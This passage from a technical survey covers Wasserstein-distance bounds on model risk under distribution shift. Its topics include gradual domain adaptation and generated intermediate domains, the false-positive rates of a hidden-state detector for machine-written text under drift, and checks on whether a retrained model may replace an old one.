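With swapped classes and β = 0, γ* leaves everything in place. The covariate shift is 0, the concept shift is 1, and the bound for a perfect source head under absolute error is 1, which equals the target risk. If the classes stay in place and only the share of label 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, both shifts are 0.3. The head h(z) = z then has a bound of 0.6 although it makes no errors, as with the entanglement bound. This happens because the bound adds both shifts even though the predictions and labels change together.

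β must be positive because W1 can have several optimal plans. Suppose the source has label 0 at z = 0 and label 1 at z = 1, and the target has label 1 at z = 1 and label 0 at z = 2, with half the mass at each point. One optimal plan moves all the mass one step to the right and changes every label. Another moves only the mass at 0 to 2 and changes no labels. Both move the mass an average distance of 1, so the concept shift would be 1 or 0 depending on which plan is used. With any β > 0 the best plan is unique, and in this example it pairs source and target points independently, which makes the concept shift 0.5.

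The proof works for any coupling, so choosing one that minimises both costs together would give a tighter bound. The minimum is the joint distance from the start of this section. With all constants equal to 1, this bound limits the rise in risk in the last example to 1, while Chen and Xia's limits it to 1.5. Their bound is looser, but it gives separate figures for the two kinds of shift.

### Estimating the two terms

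Estimating S_cov takes only unlabelled samples from both domains. In high dimensions the usual estimate is far too large, so Chen and Xia split each sample into halves, S′ and S″ for the source and T′ and T″ for the target, and compute

√|½W(S′, T′)² + ½W(S″, T″)² − ½W(S′, S″)² − ½W(T′, T″)²|.

The subtracted terms measure how far apart two samples from the same distribution appear to be. In tests on normal distributions with up to about 70 dimensions, the estimate after subtraction stayed close to the true distance. However, it can fall below the true distance, so it is not conservative like the usual estimate.

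Estimating S_con requires labelled samples from both domains. The estimate is the average distance between the labels of paired examples, and label noise inflates it. If label 1 has probability 0.9 at every point in both domains, the true concept shift is 0, but two independently drawn labels differ 18% of the time. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) measured this bias with numerical labels and a true shift of 1. The bias was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.49 when it had a standard deviation of 1.

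The choice of β depends on the scale of the representations. Suppose the two domains are identical, with label 0 at z = 0 and label 1 at z = 1 in equal shares, and h(z) = z. With β = 0.2, the value Chen and Xia (2026) use in their main experiments, the two terms add up to 0.14 instead of 0. If we shrink the representations by a factor of 100 and steepen the head to match, they add up to 0.98, because the distances are now so small relative to β that the plan pairs points almost at random. Subtracting the within-domain distances removes the error in S_cov but leaves the error of 0.49 in S_con. However, a very small β makes the estimated coupling less stable.

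### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

In 2025, Chen and Xia tested the bound on about 9,000 mutations from 180 families of enzymes. They trained a small network on one family to predict a mutated enzyme's transition temperature from 20 features, then compared the estimated bound with the absolute error on each of the other 179 families. The bound was close to the error across most of the range. When they used 60 families as the source and 120 as targets, the bound was again slightly above the error. Chen and Xia attribute the poor generalisation in this task mainly to concept shift.

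The 2026 work adds two image benchmarks, with the last layer of each network as the head. In ColoredMNIST, the task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. Colour predicts the label in the training data but has the opposite relation to it in one test domain, which resembles the swapped example. The estimated concept shift was about 1.45 on a scale where two different labels are 2 apart, so roughly 72% of the paired examples had different labels, some because of label noise. The bound followed the test error well during training. On PACS, which contains objects in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but still moved with the error within each training run.

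As with entanglement, the close agreement arises partly by construction, because the estimated concept shift and the target risk must be nearly equal when the source risk and the changes in prediction between paired points are small.

### Exact constants for a softmax head

Chen and Xia's later work also derives the exact Lipschitz constant L_h for the most common kind of head, a linear layer followed by softmax. Let w_i be the weight vector of class i, and let D be the largest distance ‖w_i − w_j‖ between any two of them. Then L_h is D/2 if the change in predicted probabilities is measured by the sum of absolute differences, and D/(2√2) if it is measured by Euclidean distance.

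The worst case occurs when two classes have probability ½ each and all others have probability 0. Moving z by a short distance t along w_i − w_j then raises one probability by tD/4 and lowers the other by the same amount. The number of classes does not appear in the constant, so a head with 1,000 classes can be as smooth as one with two.

A norm constraint on the head limits D, because D is at most √2 times the operator norm of the weight matrix. Capping the operator norm at 1 therefore guarantees a Euclidean constant of at most ½. In general, this estimate of the constant is half the operator norm, and the exact value can be far smaller. For two classes with weight vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1), the operator norm is 141, so the estimate is 71. But adding the same amount to every class's logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only the difference between the weight vectors matters. D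 is therefore 2, and the exact constant is 0.71.

### Transfer to a new set of labels

Sometimes the target task has different classes altogether, such as breeds of pets instead of everyday objects. Developers then usually keep the encoder and train a new head. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, bound the loss of the new head by comparing the target with a reference task that uses the same encoder:

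target loss ≤ re-weighted reference loss + label mismatch + τ·W_d.

The re-weighting changes the shares of the reference classes, so irrelevant ones can drop out. The label mismatch is the conditional entropy of the target label given the reference label, under a chosen map from reference classes to target classes. It is 0 if every reference class maps to a single target class, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if each one splits evenly between two. τ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in z. W_d is a joint distance with an infinite cost for changing a label, so it equals the within-class W1 averaged over classes. Before measuring W_d, the method may apply an invertible linear map to the reference representations to bring them closer to the target.

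This bound treats swapped classes differently because it applies to a retrained head. Mapping class A to B and B to A makes both the label mismatch and W_d zero, leaving only the reference loss. This is correct because the swap doesn't make the task harder for a head trained on target labels.

Mehra and colleagues measured how close the bound came to the actual loss on digit recognition. They limited τ with a gradient penalty and fixed the map between classes as a random one-to-one assignment, so the label mismatch was zero.

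| Encoder | Reference → target | Measured loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten → postal digits | 1.23 | 2.80 |
| CLIP | Handwritten → postal digits | 2.02 | 2.46 |
| CLIP | Handwritten digits → digits on photographs | 2.20 | 2.48 |
| CLIP | House numbers → postal digits | 2.02 | 2.66 |
| CLIP | House numbers → digits on photographs | 2.20 | 2.65 |

The bounds for CLIP are only 13% to 32% above the measured losses, but every bound in the table is weaker than one available without any data. A head with all weights at zero satisfies any limit on the slope and gives each of the ten digits the same probability, so its loss is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

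The bound may still help to rank models. Mehra and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, with means and covariances in place of W1, to predict which of five pretrained networks would be most accurate after full fine-tuning. A lower value should mean higher accuracy, so a good predictor has a correlation with accuracy near −1. The correlations were −0.77 for pets, −0.97 for textures and −0.72 for aircraft. With five networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so only the result for textures is convincing.

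### The price in target labels

As with entanglement, a developer who can estimate the concept shift could also measure the target risk directly. But if the encoder is fixed, the developer only has to compute the two shift terms once. They then apply to every head with a Lipschitz constant of at most L_h, including heads trained later.

The concept shift can't be measured without target labels, so the bound needs a substitute for it. The source head's predictions would again fail to detect the swapped classes, and a valid bound would have to include their unknown error. Zhan and Zeng's version for unlabelled targets uses the average size of the source labels. This can't work in general, because the average is 0 whenever all source labels are 0, whatever the target labels are.

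In their ranking experiment, Mehra and colleagues tested guesses from the transformed reference head. The correlation hardly changed for pets (−0.76) and textures (−0.91), where the guesses were mostly accurate. For aircraft, it weakened from −0.72 to −0.16.

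## Adapting through a chain of small shifts

Guessed labels are reliable when a shift is small. If a large shift builds up gradually, developers may have unlabelled data from the stages in between. For example, the yearbook photographs in the Portraits dataset run from 1905 to 2013. A model trained on photographs up to 1930 may do badly on those from 2010, but photographs from the early 1930s should resemble its training data.

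Gradual domain adaptation uses such intermediate domains. Its basic method, gradual self-training, comes from Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020). With the domains numbered from 0 (the source) to T (the target), it works as follows:

1. Train a model h_0 on the labelled source data.
2. Use h_0 to label n unlabelled examples from domain 1.
3. Train a new model h_1 on these examples and labels.
4. Use h_1 to label domain 2, and continue in this way until h_T has learned from the labels that h_(T−1) gives to the target.

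The procedure uses no true labels after step 1. The guessed labels can be soft (the model's raw scores) or hard (scores rounded to the nearest class).

### The one-step lemma

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, begin with a single model h and two neighbouring domains μ and ν. Labels are −1 or 1, h has Lipschitz constant R, and the loss has Lipschitz constant ρ in both the prediction and the label. Then

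|risk_μ(h) − risk_ν(h)| ≤ ρ√(R² + 1)·W_p(μ, ν).

The distance is between input-label pairs, as with the joint transport in the previous section. The Wasserstein distance W_p averages the p-th power of the distances moved and then takes the p-th root.

For the proof, take any coupling that pairs (x, y) from μ with (x′, y′) from ν. For each pair,

|ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(h(x′), y′)| ≤ ρ|h(x) − h(x′)| + ρ|y − y′|
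≤ ρ(R‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|)
≤ ρ√(R² + 1)·√(‖x − x′‖² + |y − y′|²).

The last line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its final square root is the Euclidean distance between the two input-label pairs. Averaging over the optimal coupling gives the bound with W1, and the bound also holds with W_p because W1 is never larger than W_p.

Evaluating this distance requires labels from both domains. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, try to avoid needing the labels by assuming that they depend on the representation z in the same way in every domain. They state that the joint distance then reduces to the distance between the distributions of z, but this is not true in general. Suppose the label is the sign of z and all the mass moves from −0.1 to 0.1. The representations move by 0.2, but every label changes from −1 to 1, so the joint distance is about 2.

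### Additive and exponential growth

The lemma is about a fixed model, whereas self-training replaces the model at every step. Let h be the old model and ĥ the new one, trained on n examples from μ with soft labels from h. Since h fits its own labels perfectly, training can reach zero loss, and then ĥ agrees with h on every example in the sample. The two models therefore have the same risk on μ up to a sampling error of order 1/√n, and the lemma gives

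risk_μ(ĥ) ≤ risk_ν(h) + ρ√(R² + 1)·W_p(μ, ν) + O(1/√n).

Over T steps the extra terms add up. If Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains,

target risk of h_T ≤ source risk of h_0 + O(TΔ + T/√n).

Kumar and colleagues' bound from 2020 grows exponentially instead. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 if the model's score for the right label is negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. As Wang and colleagues restate it, and leaving out sampling error, one step gives

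risk_μ(ĥ) ≤ 2/(1 − RΔ∞)·risk_ν(h) + ε*.

Here ε* is the lowest risk on μ any permitted model achieves, and Δ∞ is the longest distance any example moves under the best plan that transports each class onto itself. The bound requires RΔ∞ to be less than 1.

The factor is easy to derive for hard labels. If h mislabels an example in the new domain, the example's counterpart in the old domain is at most Δ∞ away, so h's score for the right label there was at most RΔ∞ and its loss was at least 1 − RΔ∞. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most risk_ν(h)/(1 − RΔ∞). This share counts twice because wrong labels can make the best permitted model look worse in training by that amount and make ĥ look better than it is by the same amount.

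These factors multiply along the chain. Each is at least 2, even when the steps are tiny, so their product after ten steps is at least 1,024.

Wang and colleagues stress that their bound covers all Lipschitz losses and every W_p, while the earlier one needs the ramp loss and a maximum distance that a few outliers can inflate. But the errors add instead of multiplying because of the assumption that the new model reproduces the old model's outputs on the sample, not because of either difference. With hard labels this assumption generally fails, because the new model learns the rounded scores instead of the scores themselves.

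### What the chain gains

By the triangle inequality, the steps of a chain are together at least as long as the direct distance from source to target, so a chain never shortens the transport. The additive bound also gives no reason to use one. Applying the lemma once to the unchanged source model gives

target risk of h_0 ≤ source risk of h_0 + ρ√(R² + 1)·W_p(source, target),

which is at least as good as the additive bound for the chain.

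An example shows how the chain can help. Suppose class A is at (1, 0) and class B is at (−1, 0), in equal shares. A linear head scores each point by its first coordinate, so its ramp loss is 0. The data then rotate by 180°, so the two classes swap places. As in the earlier examples, the source and target representations alone don't reveal the swap, and the source head misclassifies every target point.

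With four intermediate domains, each of the five steps is a rotation of 36°. After the first step, the head's score for the right label is cos 36° = 0.81 at both points, and all its hard labels are correct. The only linear head with norm at most 1 that has zero ramp loss on these labels is the old head rotated by 36°. After four more steps, the head classifies the target perfectly.

The intermediate domains contain information about which way each class moved, which the source and target alone don't. Short steps preserve this information because a label becomes wrong only when an example crosses the decision boundary. Five short steps may therefore cause no errors where one long step fails, even though the path is longer (3.1 in this example, compared with a direct joint distance of 2).

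The additive bound ranks the two options in the wrong order. Ignoring sampling error, it is 4.4 for the chain and 2.8 for the unchanged source head, while the true losses are 0 and 1. Both bounds also exceed 1, the maximum ramp loss. The exponential bound for the chain equals the true loss of 0 because there is no initial error to multiply.

The norm constraint is essential because without it, the head could reach zero loss after the first rotation by scaling up its weights by a factor of 1/0.81 instead of turning. If it did this again at the next step, its labels would be wrong from the third step onwards. Soft labels create the same risk, since the old head already fits its own scores. He and colleagues found in their experiments that regularisation, including dropout and early stopping, was important to the success of gradual self-training.

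### The best number of steps

With more steps, each set of guessed labels is more accurate, but there are more rounds in which errors can grow. The exponential bound captures this trade-off if the path is fixed. In the rotation example R is 1, and with T equal steps each point moves a distance of 2 sin(90°/T) per step. The factor for the whole chain is then as follows:

| Number of steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
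|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per step | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Factor on the source loss | no bound | 5,280 | 3,940 | 5,080 | 43,600 |

Five steps give the best bound. Wang and colleagues read the exponential bound as implying that more intermediate domains always make the result worse, but this holds only if adding domains doesn't shorten the steps. Even with five steps, the factor is so large that a source loss of 0.03% makes the bound larger than 1.

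Wang and colleagues derive a best number of steps from their additive bound instead. They treat the chain as one long sequence of nT examples, which adds a term that falls as T grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on T is

f(T) = TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = [2(1 + Δ√n)]^(−2/3).

However, this value is always below 0.63, so the formula gives an optimum of less than one step. The constants and logarithms could raise the optimum, but the analysis doesn't determine by how much. Wang and colleagues also cap the average step length at Δ_max, so a chain spanning a direct distance L needs at least L/Δ_max steps. The additive bound gives no way to choose Δ_max, whereas the exponential bound at least requires steps shorter than 1/R.

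Their experiments show an optimal number of steps. They trained small networks on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, Portraits and a dataset of forest cover types. On all four datasets and at each of the three sample sizes they tried, the target error, averaged over 20 runs, first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

### Generating missing domains

Often there are few intermediate domains or none. He and colleagues generate them by optimal transport in representation space, with a method called GOAT. The total length of a chain equals the direct distance if its domains lie in order on a Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path between two distributions. To construct one, the method encodes both samples with a frozen encoder and solves the transport problem between them. For each pair (z, z′) in the optimal plan, it then places a point at

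(1 − t/T)·z + (t/T)·z′,

with the weight that the plan gives to the pair. The points for a given t form intermediate domain t. The head then goes through gradual self-training on the generated domains. If some real intermediate domains exist, the method fills the gap between each pair of neighbours.

The space in which intermediate domains are generated matters because averaging the pixels of an upright digit and a rotated one produces two overlaid digits rather than a half-rotated one. In a test on rotated digits, accuracy was highest when the domains were generated from the output of the second of four convolutional layers. It was much lower with raw pixels and also fell with deeper layers.

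The table shows target accuracy with self-training alone and, after the arrow, with three generated domains in each gap.

| Dataset | No real intermediate domains | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 45° | 50.3% → 48.2% | 61.6% → 68.1% | 75.5% → 86.4% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 40.5% → 75.7% | 67.6% → 89.0% | 77.4% → 91.0% |
| Portraits | 73.3% → 73.6% | 77.0% → 79.9% | 82.0% → 82.4% |
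| Forest cover | 63.0% → 66.2% | 66.9% → 69.3% | 67.7% → 69.7% |

Real intermediate domains helped on every dataset. Generated ones helped most when the shift added the same number to every pixel value. In that case, the true path between images is a straight line. A rotation follows a curve, which straight lines approximate well only if real domains divide it into short pieces. This may be why generated domains didn't help with rotation until there were two real ones. For Portraits, the gains from generated domains with zero and four real domains are well within the uncertainty of the five runs.

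The pairing also matters. He and colleagues tested this on rotated digits with two real intermediate domains. When they replaced the optimal plan with random pairs, the generated domains gave almost no benefit over plain self-training. The optimal plan did nearly as well as pairing each digit with its own rotated copy.

They also compared GOAT with methods that adapt in one step. With two real intermediate domains, GOAT reached 68.1% on rotated digits, while a deep version of JDOT reached 51.6% and DANN 44.6%, but these two methods had no access to the intermediate data. Without that data, GOAT reached 48.2%, no better than JDOT. It was clearly ahead only on shifted pixel values, with 75.7% against 65.8%.

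Generated domains can't replace the information in real intermediate domains. When two classes swap places between source and target, the optimal transport plan between the unlabelled samples moves nothing. Every generated domain is then a copy of the source, and the final head is wrong on the whole target.

### A flow towards the target

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, generate the domains one after another. From the current distribution p_t, the next one is the distribution q that minimises

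W2(q, p_t)²/(2η) + KL(q, target).

W2 is the Wasserstein-2 distance. The first term penalises movement, the second penalises the remaining difference from the target, and η sets the step size. Moving straight to the target would make the first term W2(target, p_t)²/(2η) and the second zero, so the KL divergence that remains after the best step is at most W2(target, p_t)²/(2η).

Earlier flow methods need an estimate of the target's probability density, and errors in it push points to the wrong places. Chen and colleagues switch to the dual problem, which involves only averages over samples. They keep one of the two price functions and eliminate the other with a c-transform, which makes the problem "semi-dual". In its basic form, this requires adversarial training of the price function w against a transport map M, which is unstable. An entropy penalty on the transport plan, of the kind Chen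 and Xia use, removes the contest. Each step then has three parts:

1. Fit w to samples from the current distribution and the target.
2. Fit the map M by minimising the average of ‖x − M(x)‖²/(2η) − w(M(x)).
3. Move every point x to M(x) and update the classifier on the moved points.

Chen and colleagues compared nine other adaptation methods on the same low-dimensional features. The strongest of these on two of the three tasks was a 2025 method that adds dynamic weighting to self-training.

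| Target accuracy | Portraits | Digits rotated by 45° | Digits rotated by 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 71.2% | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| Gradual self-training, four intermediate domains | 76.1% | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| GOAT | 74.9% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
| Self-training with dynamic weighting | 84.3% | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Semi-dual flow | 86.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |

The entropy penalty accounts for much of this result. With adversarial training in its place, accuracy on Portraits fell from 86.4% to 74.8%.

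The gains were smaller on Office-Home, a benchmark with twelve transfer tasks between four styles of object images. Starting from the features of CoVi, the strongest existing method in the comparison, the flow raised mean accuracy from 73.1% to 73.5%, improving results on seven tasks and worsening them on five. Starting from the weaker features of a 2018 method, it raised the mean from 65.7% to 71.0%.

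The guarantee for this method is additive too. Let ι be the Lipschitz constant of the loss and ζ that of the classifier. Apart from sampling error and the source risk of a reference model, the bound is

target risk ≤ source risk + ιζ·(sum of W1 over all steps) + ι·(sum of label changes over all steps).

Each label change is the average difference between the true labelling functions of two neighbouring domains. As in Wang and colleagues' proof, retraining adds only sampling error to this bound, so the bound doesn't explain the gains either.

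In practice, Chen and colleagues treat ι as a bounded constant, since the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to any one raw score is at most 1 in absolute value. For ζ, they use the product of the layers' operator norms. They note that spectral or weight normalisation can limit both constants.

Chen and colleagues propose estimating the label changes by comparing the labels that consecutive models predict, but this can miss a complete failure. If two classes have swapped places and there are no real intermediate domains, the flow leaves every point where it is and nothing causes the model to change. Both sums are estimated as zero, so the estimated bound for a perfect source model is 0, although its target risk is 1. They list the assumption that labels stay the same along the path among their method's limitations.

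## A detector with a threshold that reads hidden states

Most of the bounds so far limit an average loss that changes gradually with the representation. Many systems instead compare a score with a threshold and answer yes or no, and their users care how often the answer is wrong. For example, a university that checks essays for machine-written text needs to know how many human-written essays the software will flag as machine-written.

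Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, describe a detector that uses the hidden states of a language model, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The model only reads the text, and its weights stay fixed. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the text through the model (Llama-3.1-8B by default) and add a vector v, the steering vector, to every token's hidden state at layer 11.
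2. Let the later layers process the altered states as usual.
3. Average the states of the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers, and rescale the average to length 1. The result is the representation z.
4. Compute the score s = (μ1 − μ0)·z, where μ1 and μ0 are the mean directions of machine-written and human-written training texts, also of length 1.
5. Flag the text as machine-written if s is above a threshold τ.

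Training adjusts only v and the two directions, typically on 512 pairs of texts. On held-out texts, steering lowered the scores of human-written texts by 1.67 on average and raised those of machine-written texts by 0.39, even though v was the same for both.

Because z has length 1, its scale is fixed and W1 has a definite meaning. The head is a single linear function, so the Lipschitz constant of the score is L = ‖μ1 − μ0‖, which is at most 2 under the norm constraints.

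### Calibration without a shift

To set τ, the developer scores n human-written texts that played no part in training. The threshold is the lowest value that at most a share α of them exceed. If new human texts come from the same distribution and no two scores tie, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|false-positive rate − α| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n.

This holds regardless of how well the score detects machine-written text. With 1,000 calibration texts and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 4.4 percentage points, so a detector set to 1% could have a false-positive rate of up to 5.4%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,600 texts. In practice the rate varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for 1,000 texts. The formula is loose because the inequality behind it covers all thresholds at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where sampling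 noise is largest.

Liang and Li calibrated a detector to a 1% false-positive rate on texts from four generators and their human counterparts. On four test sets of the same kind, the rates were 0.9%, 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.3%, all within sampling error of 1%.

### Replacing the jump with a ramp

The false-positive rate is the expected value of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. This function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the basic inequality doesn't apply.

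The remedy is to replace the jump with a ramp r(s) that is 0 up to τ − ε, rises in a straight line to 1 at τ, and stays at 1 from there. Its slope is 1/ε in the score and therefore at most L/ε in z. Let P and Q be the source and target distributions of z for human-written texts only. Then

target false-positive rate ≤ E_Q r
≤ E_P r + (L/ε)·W1
≤ source false-positive rate + P(τ − ε < s ≤ τ) + (L/ε)·W1.

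The first line holds because the ramp is never below the jump, and the second is the basic inequality. The third holds because the ramp is 0 below τ − ε and at most 1 above it.

A narrow ramp includes fewer source texts but is steeper. If the density of source scores just below τ is at most c, the increase is at most cε + L·W1/ε. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = √(L·W1/c), which gives

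increase ≤ 2√(c·L·W1).

With c = L = 1 and a drift of only W1 = 0.01, the best ramp has width 0.1 and the false-positive rate can rise by up to 0.2. This bound scales with the square root of W1, so W1 has to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound by a factor of 10.

The ramp averages ½ over its width, so cε can be replaced by cε/2, which improves the bound to √(2c·L·W1), or 0.14 in the example. No better bound is possible from c, L and W1 alone. If the scores have density 1 below τ, an adversary can take the 14% of texts with scores closest below the threshold and move each score just past it. These scores move by 0.07 on average, so the average move over all texts is 0.01.

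The same square root is standard in probability theory. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) shows that the distribution functions of any random variable and a standard normal one differ by at most (2/π)^(1/4)·√W1. This is √(2c·W1) with c ≈ 0.40, the peak density of the standard normal distribution. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) notes that a bound of this kind holds whenever one of the two distributions has a bounded density.

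Conformal prediction has a similar problem. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and it includes a label by comparing a score with a threshold. If the scores shift, the actual probability can fall below the chosen one. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) bound the gap between the chosen and actual probabilities with a Wasserstein distance and train representations to reduce the bound. On six datasets, their method reduced the gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach.

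### The ramp as the exact worst case

The ramp also appears in the dual problem of worst-case training. There, an adversary who moves a correctly classified point across the decision boundary gains 1 minus a penalty of γ times the point's distance from the boundary. If the penalty would exceed 1, the adversary leaves the point in place and gains nothing, so the gain is a ramp function of distance. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that for linear classifiers, minimising the worst-case error amounts to minimising a ramp loss plus a regularisation term.

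The adversary's best strategy is to move the points closest to the boundary first. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured the damage this does to image classifiers. One network classified 84.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When attacks could change every pixel of every image by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, its accuracy fell to 55.5%. When the same limit applied only to the average change per image, as in a W1 ball, accuracy fell to 12.9%. Worst-case accuracy may be lower still, because the attacks don't necessarily find the smallest change that causes an error.

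### Liang and Li's bound for both kinds of error

Liang and Li assume that W1 between source and target representations is at most E, separately for human-written and machine-written texts. In their theory, the score also carries a positive factor κ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 2κ. Their proposition states, for any ε > 0,

target false-positive rate ≤ α + calibration error + P(τ − ε ≤ s ≤ τ) + 2κE/ε,

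target miss rate ≤ source miss rate at the threshold τ + ε + 2κE/ε.

The proof replaces the ramp with an optimal coupling, which pairs each source text with a target text. If the two representations are within ε/(2κ) of each other, their scores differ by at most ε, so a flagged target text has a paired source text that scored above τ − ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a share 2κE/ε of the pairs are more than ε/(2κ) apart. This gives the ramp bound with L = 2κ, but without the improved constant. The factor κ doesn't affect the bound at the best ε, since doubling κ also doubles the scores, the threshold and that ε.

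The proposition doesn't specify ε or state the square root. The bound doesn't support Liang and Li's conclusion that performance "degrades gracefully" as the shift grows. A square root is steepest at zero, so the permitted error grows fastest when the shift is smallest.

A strict threshold helps, because few human texts score close to it. Suppose human scores follow a standard normal distribution, L = 1, and τ = 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. For W1 = 0.01, the proposition with the best ε bounds the rate at 5.2%, ignoring calibration error, and the true worst case is 4.0%. A drift of a hundredth of a standard deviation can therefore quadruple the number of false accusations. If the drift instead raises every score by 0.01, the rate rises only to 1.03%. The bound is the same in both cases, because W1 doesn't depend on which texts moved.

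Liang and Li do not estimate E in any of their experiments, so it is unknown how tight the proposition's bound is in practice. Estimating W1 between representations with thousands of coordinates would be impractical, but W1 between the two distributions of the score can replace L·W1 in the bound and is never larger. It is easy to estimate because the score is a single number. The estimate still requires target texts known to be human-written, and a developer could use those texts to recalibrate the threshold instead.

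### New generators, paraphrases and other benchmarks

Liang and Li tested the detector on texts that recent models had written or revised. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Trained on texts from | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100.0% | 60.5% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
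| GPT-5.4-nano | 99.5% | 70.3% | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 56.8% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Changing the generator often reduced detection a great deal, but the size of the shift isn't the only factor. Texts from GPT-5.4 were hard to detect even after training on them, and the detector trained on GPT-5.4-nano found slightly more of Qwen3-8B's texts than the one trained on Qwen3-8B itself. The losses were smaller on older generators. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 found 83% of the texts from Claude-Instant and at least 92% of those from two other generators.

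Without an attack, the detector found 96.7% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Changing individual characters or words left the detection rate above 90%. Rewriting the texts lowered it further, to 84.9% after paraphrasing with a tool called DIPPER, 67.3% after translation into another language and back, and 23.6% after polishing.

Polishing had a much smaller effect on AUROC, which fell from 98.9% to 82.1%. AUROC is the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one. For a machine-written text with score s, this probability is the share of human texts that score below s. That share rises with s at a rate of at most c, where c now bounds the density of human scores everywhere. AUROC is therefore the average of a Lipschitz function over the machine-written texts. If only those texts drift, AUROC changes by at most c·L·W1, with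 no square root. A developer who monitors only AUROC can miss a collapse in performance at the threshold.

Liang and Li trained a detector on one benchmark and tested it on texts from three others, so the human texts changed too. The detector found 61% of machine-written texts at 256 tokens and 99% at 2,048 tokens. On the original benchmark, where texts average 267 tokens, a detector with a slightly newer observer found about 98%.

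None of these tests measures how many more human authors the detector would wrongly flag after a shift. In each test, Liang and Li measured the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% on the human test texts, which amounts to choosing a new threshold with labels from the target. A university that kept its old threshold could see a different false-positive rate, and the first half of the proposition addresses that risk.

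### When cross-entropy and accuracy disagree

One could avoid the jump by bounding a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, and treating the result as a statement about accuracy. Le and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. They compare models by their worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball in which inputs move but labels stay fixed. Ranking models by a surrogate loss always agrees with ranking them by error rate only if the loss has the form

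b_y + a·(1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right),

with a > 0 and a constant b_y for each label y. Such a loss jumps exactly as the error rate does, so no smooth loss qualifies.

At any positive radius, there are data for which a model with a worst-case error rate close to 1 has lower worst-case cross-entropy than a model that makes no errors anywhere in the ball. This is possible because the loss on an error can be as low as log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the loss on a correct prediction among K classes can be almost log K. With ten classes, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.11 and every other label slightly less is correct with a loss of 2.2, while a model that gives the right label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51 is incorrect with a loss of 0.71.

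Even with only two classes, as in a detector, a model can have lower cross-entropy than another and much lower accuracy. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.501 on every text has an accuracy of 100% and a cross-entropy of 0.691. One that gives it 0.499 on 99% of texts and nearly 1 on the rest has an accuracy of 1% and a cross-entropy of 0.688.

These constructions are extreme, and the theorem does not show how often trained models disagree in this way. Le and colleagues found a milder case on CIFAR-10 when they compared a reference network with eight others under attacks within a Wasserstein limit. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference at all three Wasserstein distances they tried.

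A bound on the level of cross-entropy also limits the error rate. Each error has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most the cross-entropy divided by 0.69. A bound of 0.1 on the target therefore limits the error rate to about 14%. Bounds above 0.69 don't limit it at all, and those that Mehra and colleagues obtained for digit recognition were all far above that level.

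A bound on the change in cross-entropy is even weaker. If drift lowers the probability of the right label from 0.501 to 0.499 on every text, cross-entropy rises by only 0.004, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. To bound the change in accuracy, one also needs to know how many source examples lie close to the decision boundary, as in the ramp argument.

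## Deciding whether an updated model may replace the old one

After a shift, developers often retrain their model on the new data. The new model may do worse on the original data, which is a problem if some users still produce such data, as when one hospital department keeps the old scanner after the others have switched. TRACE (Theoretical Risk Attribution under Covariate-shift Effects), a method from February 2026, bounds how much the source risk changes when a new model replaces the old one. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't.

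### From the old model to the new one

Let f be the old model, trained on a sample from the source P, and f′ the new one, trained on a sample from the target Q. TRACE gets from the source risk of f to that of f′ in five steps and limits the change at each:

| Step | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f, from P to the source sample | generalisation gap of f |
| 2 | f, from the source sample to the target sample | L(f)·W1 between the samples, plus label noise |
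| 3 | from f to f′ on the target sample | ρ times the average of ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ |
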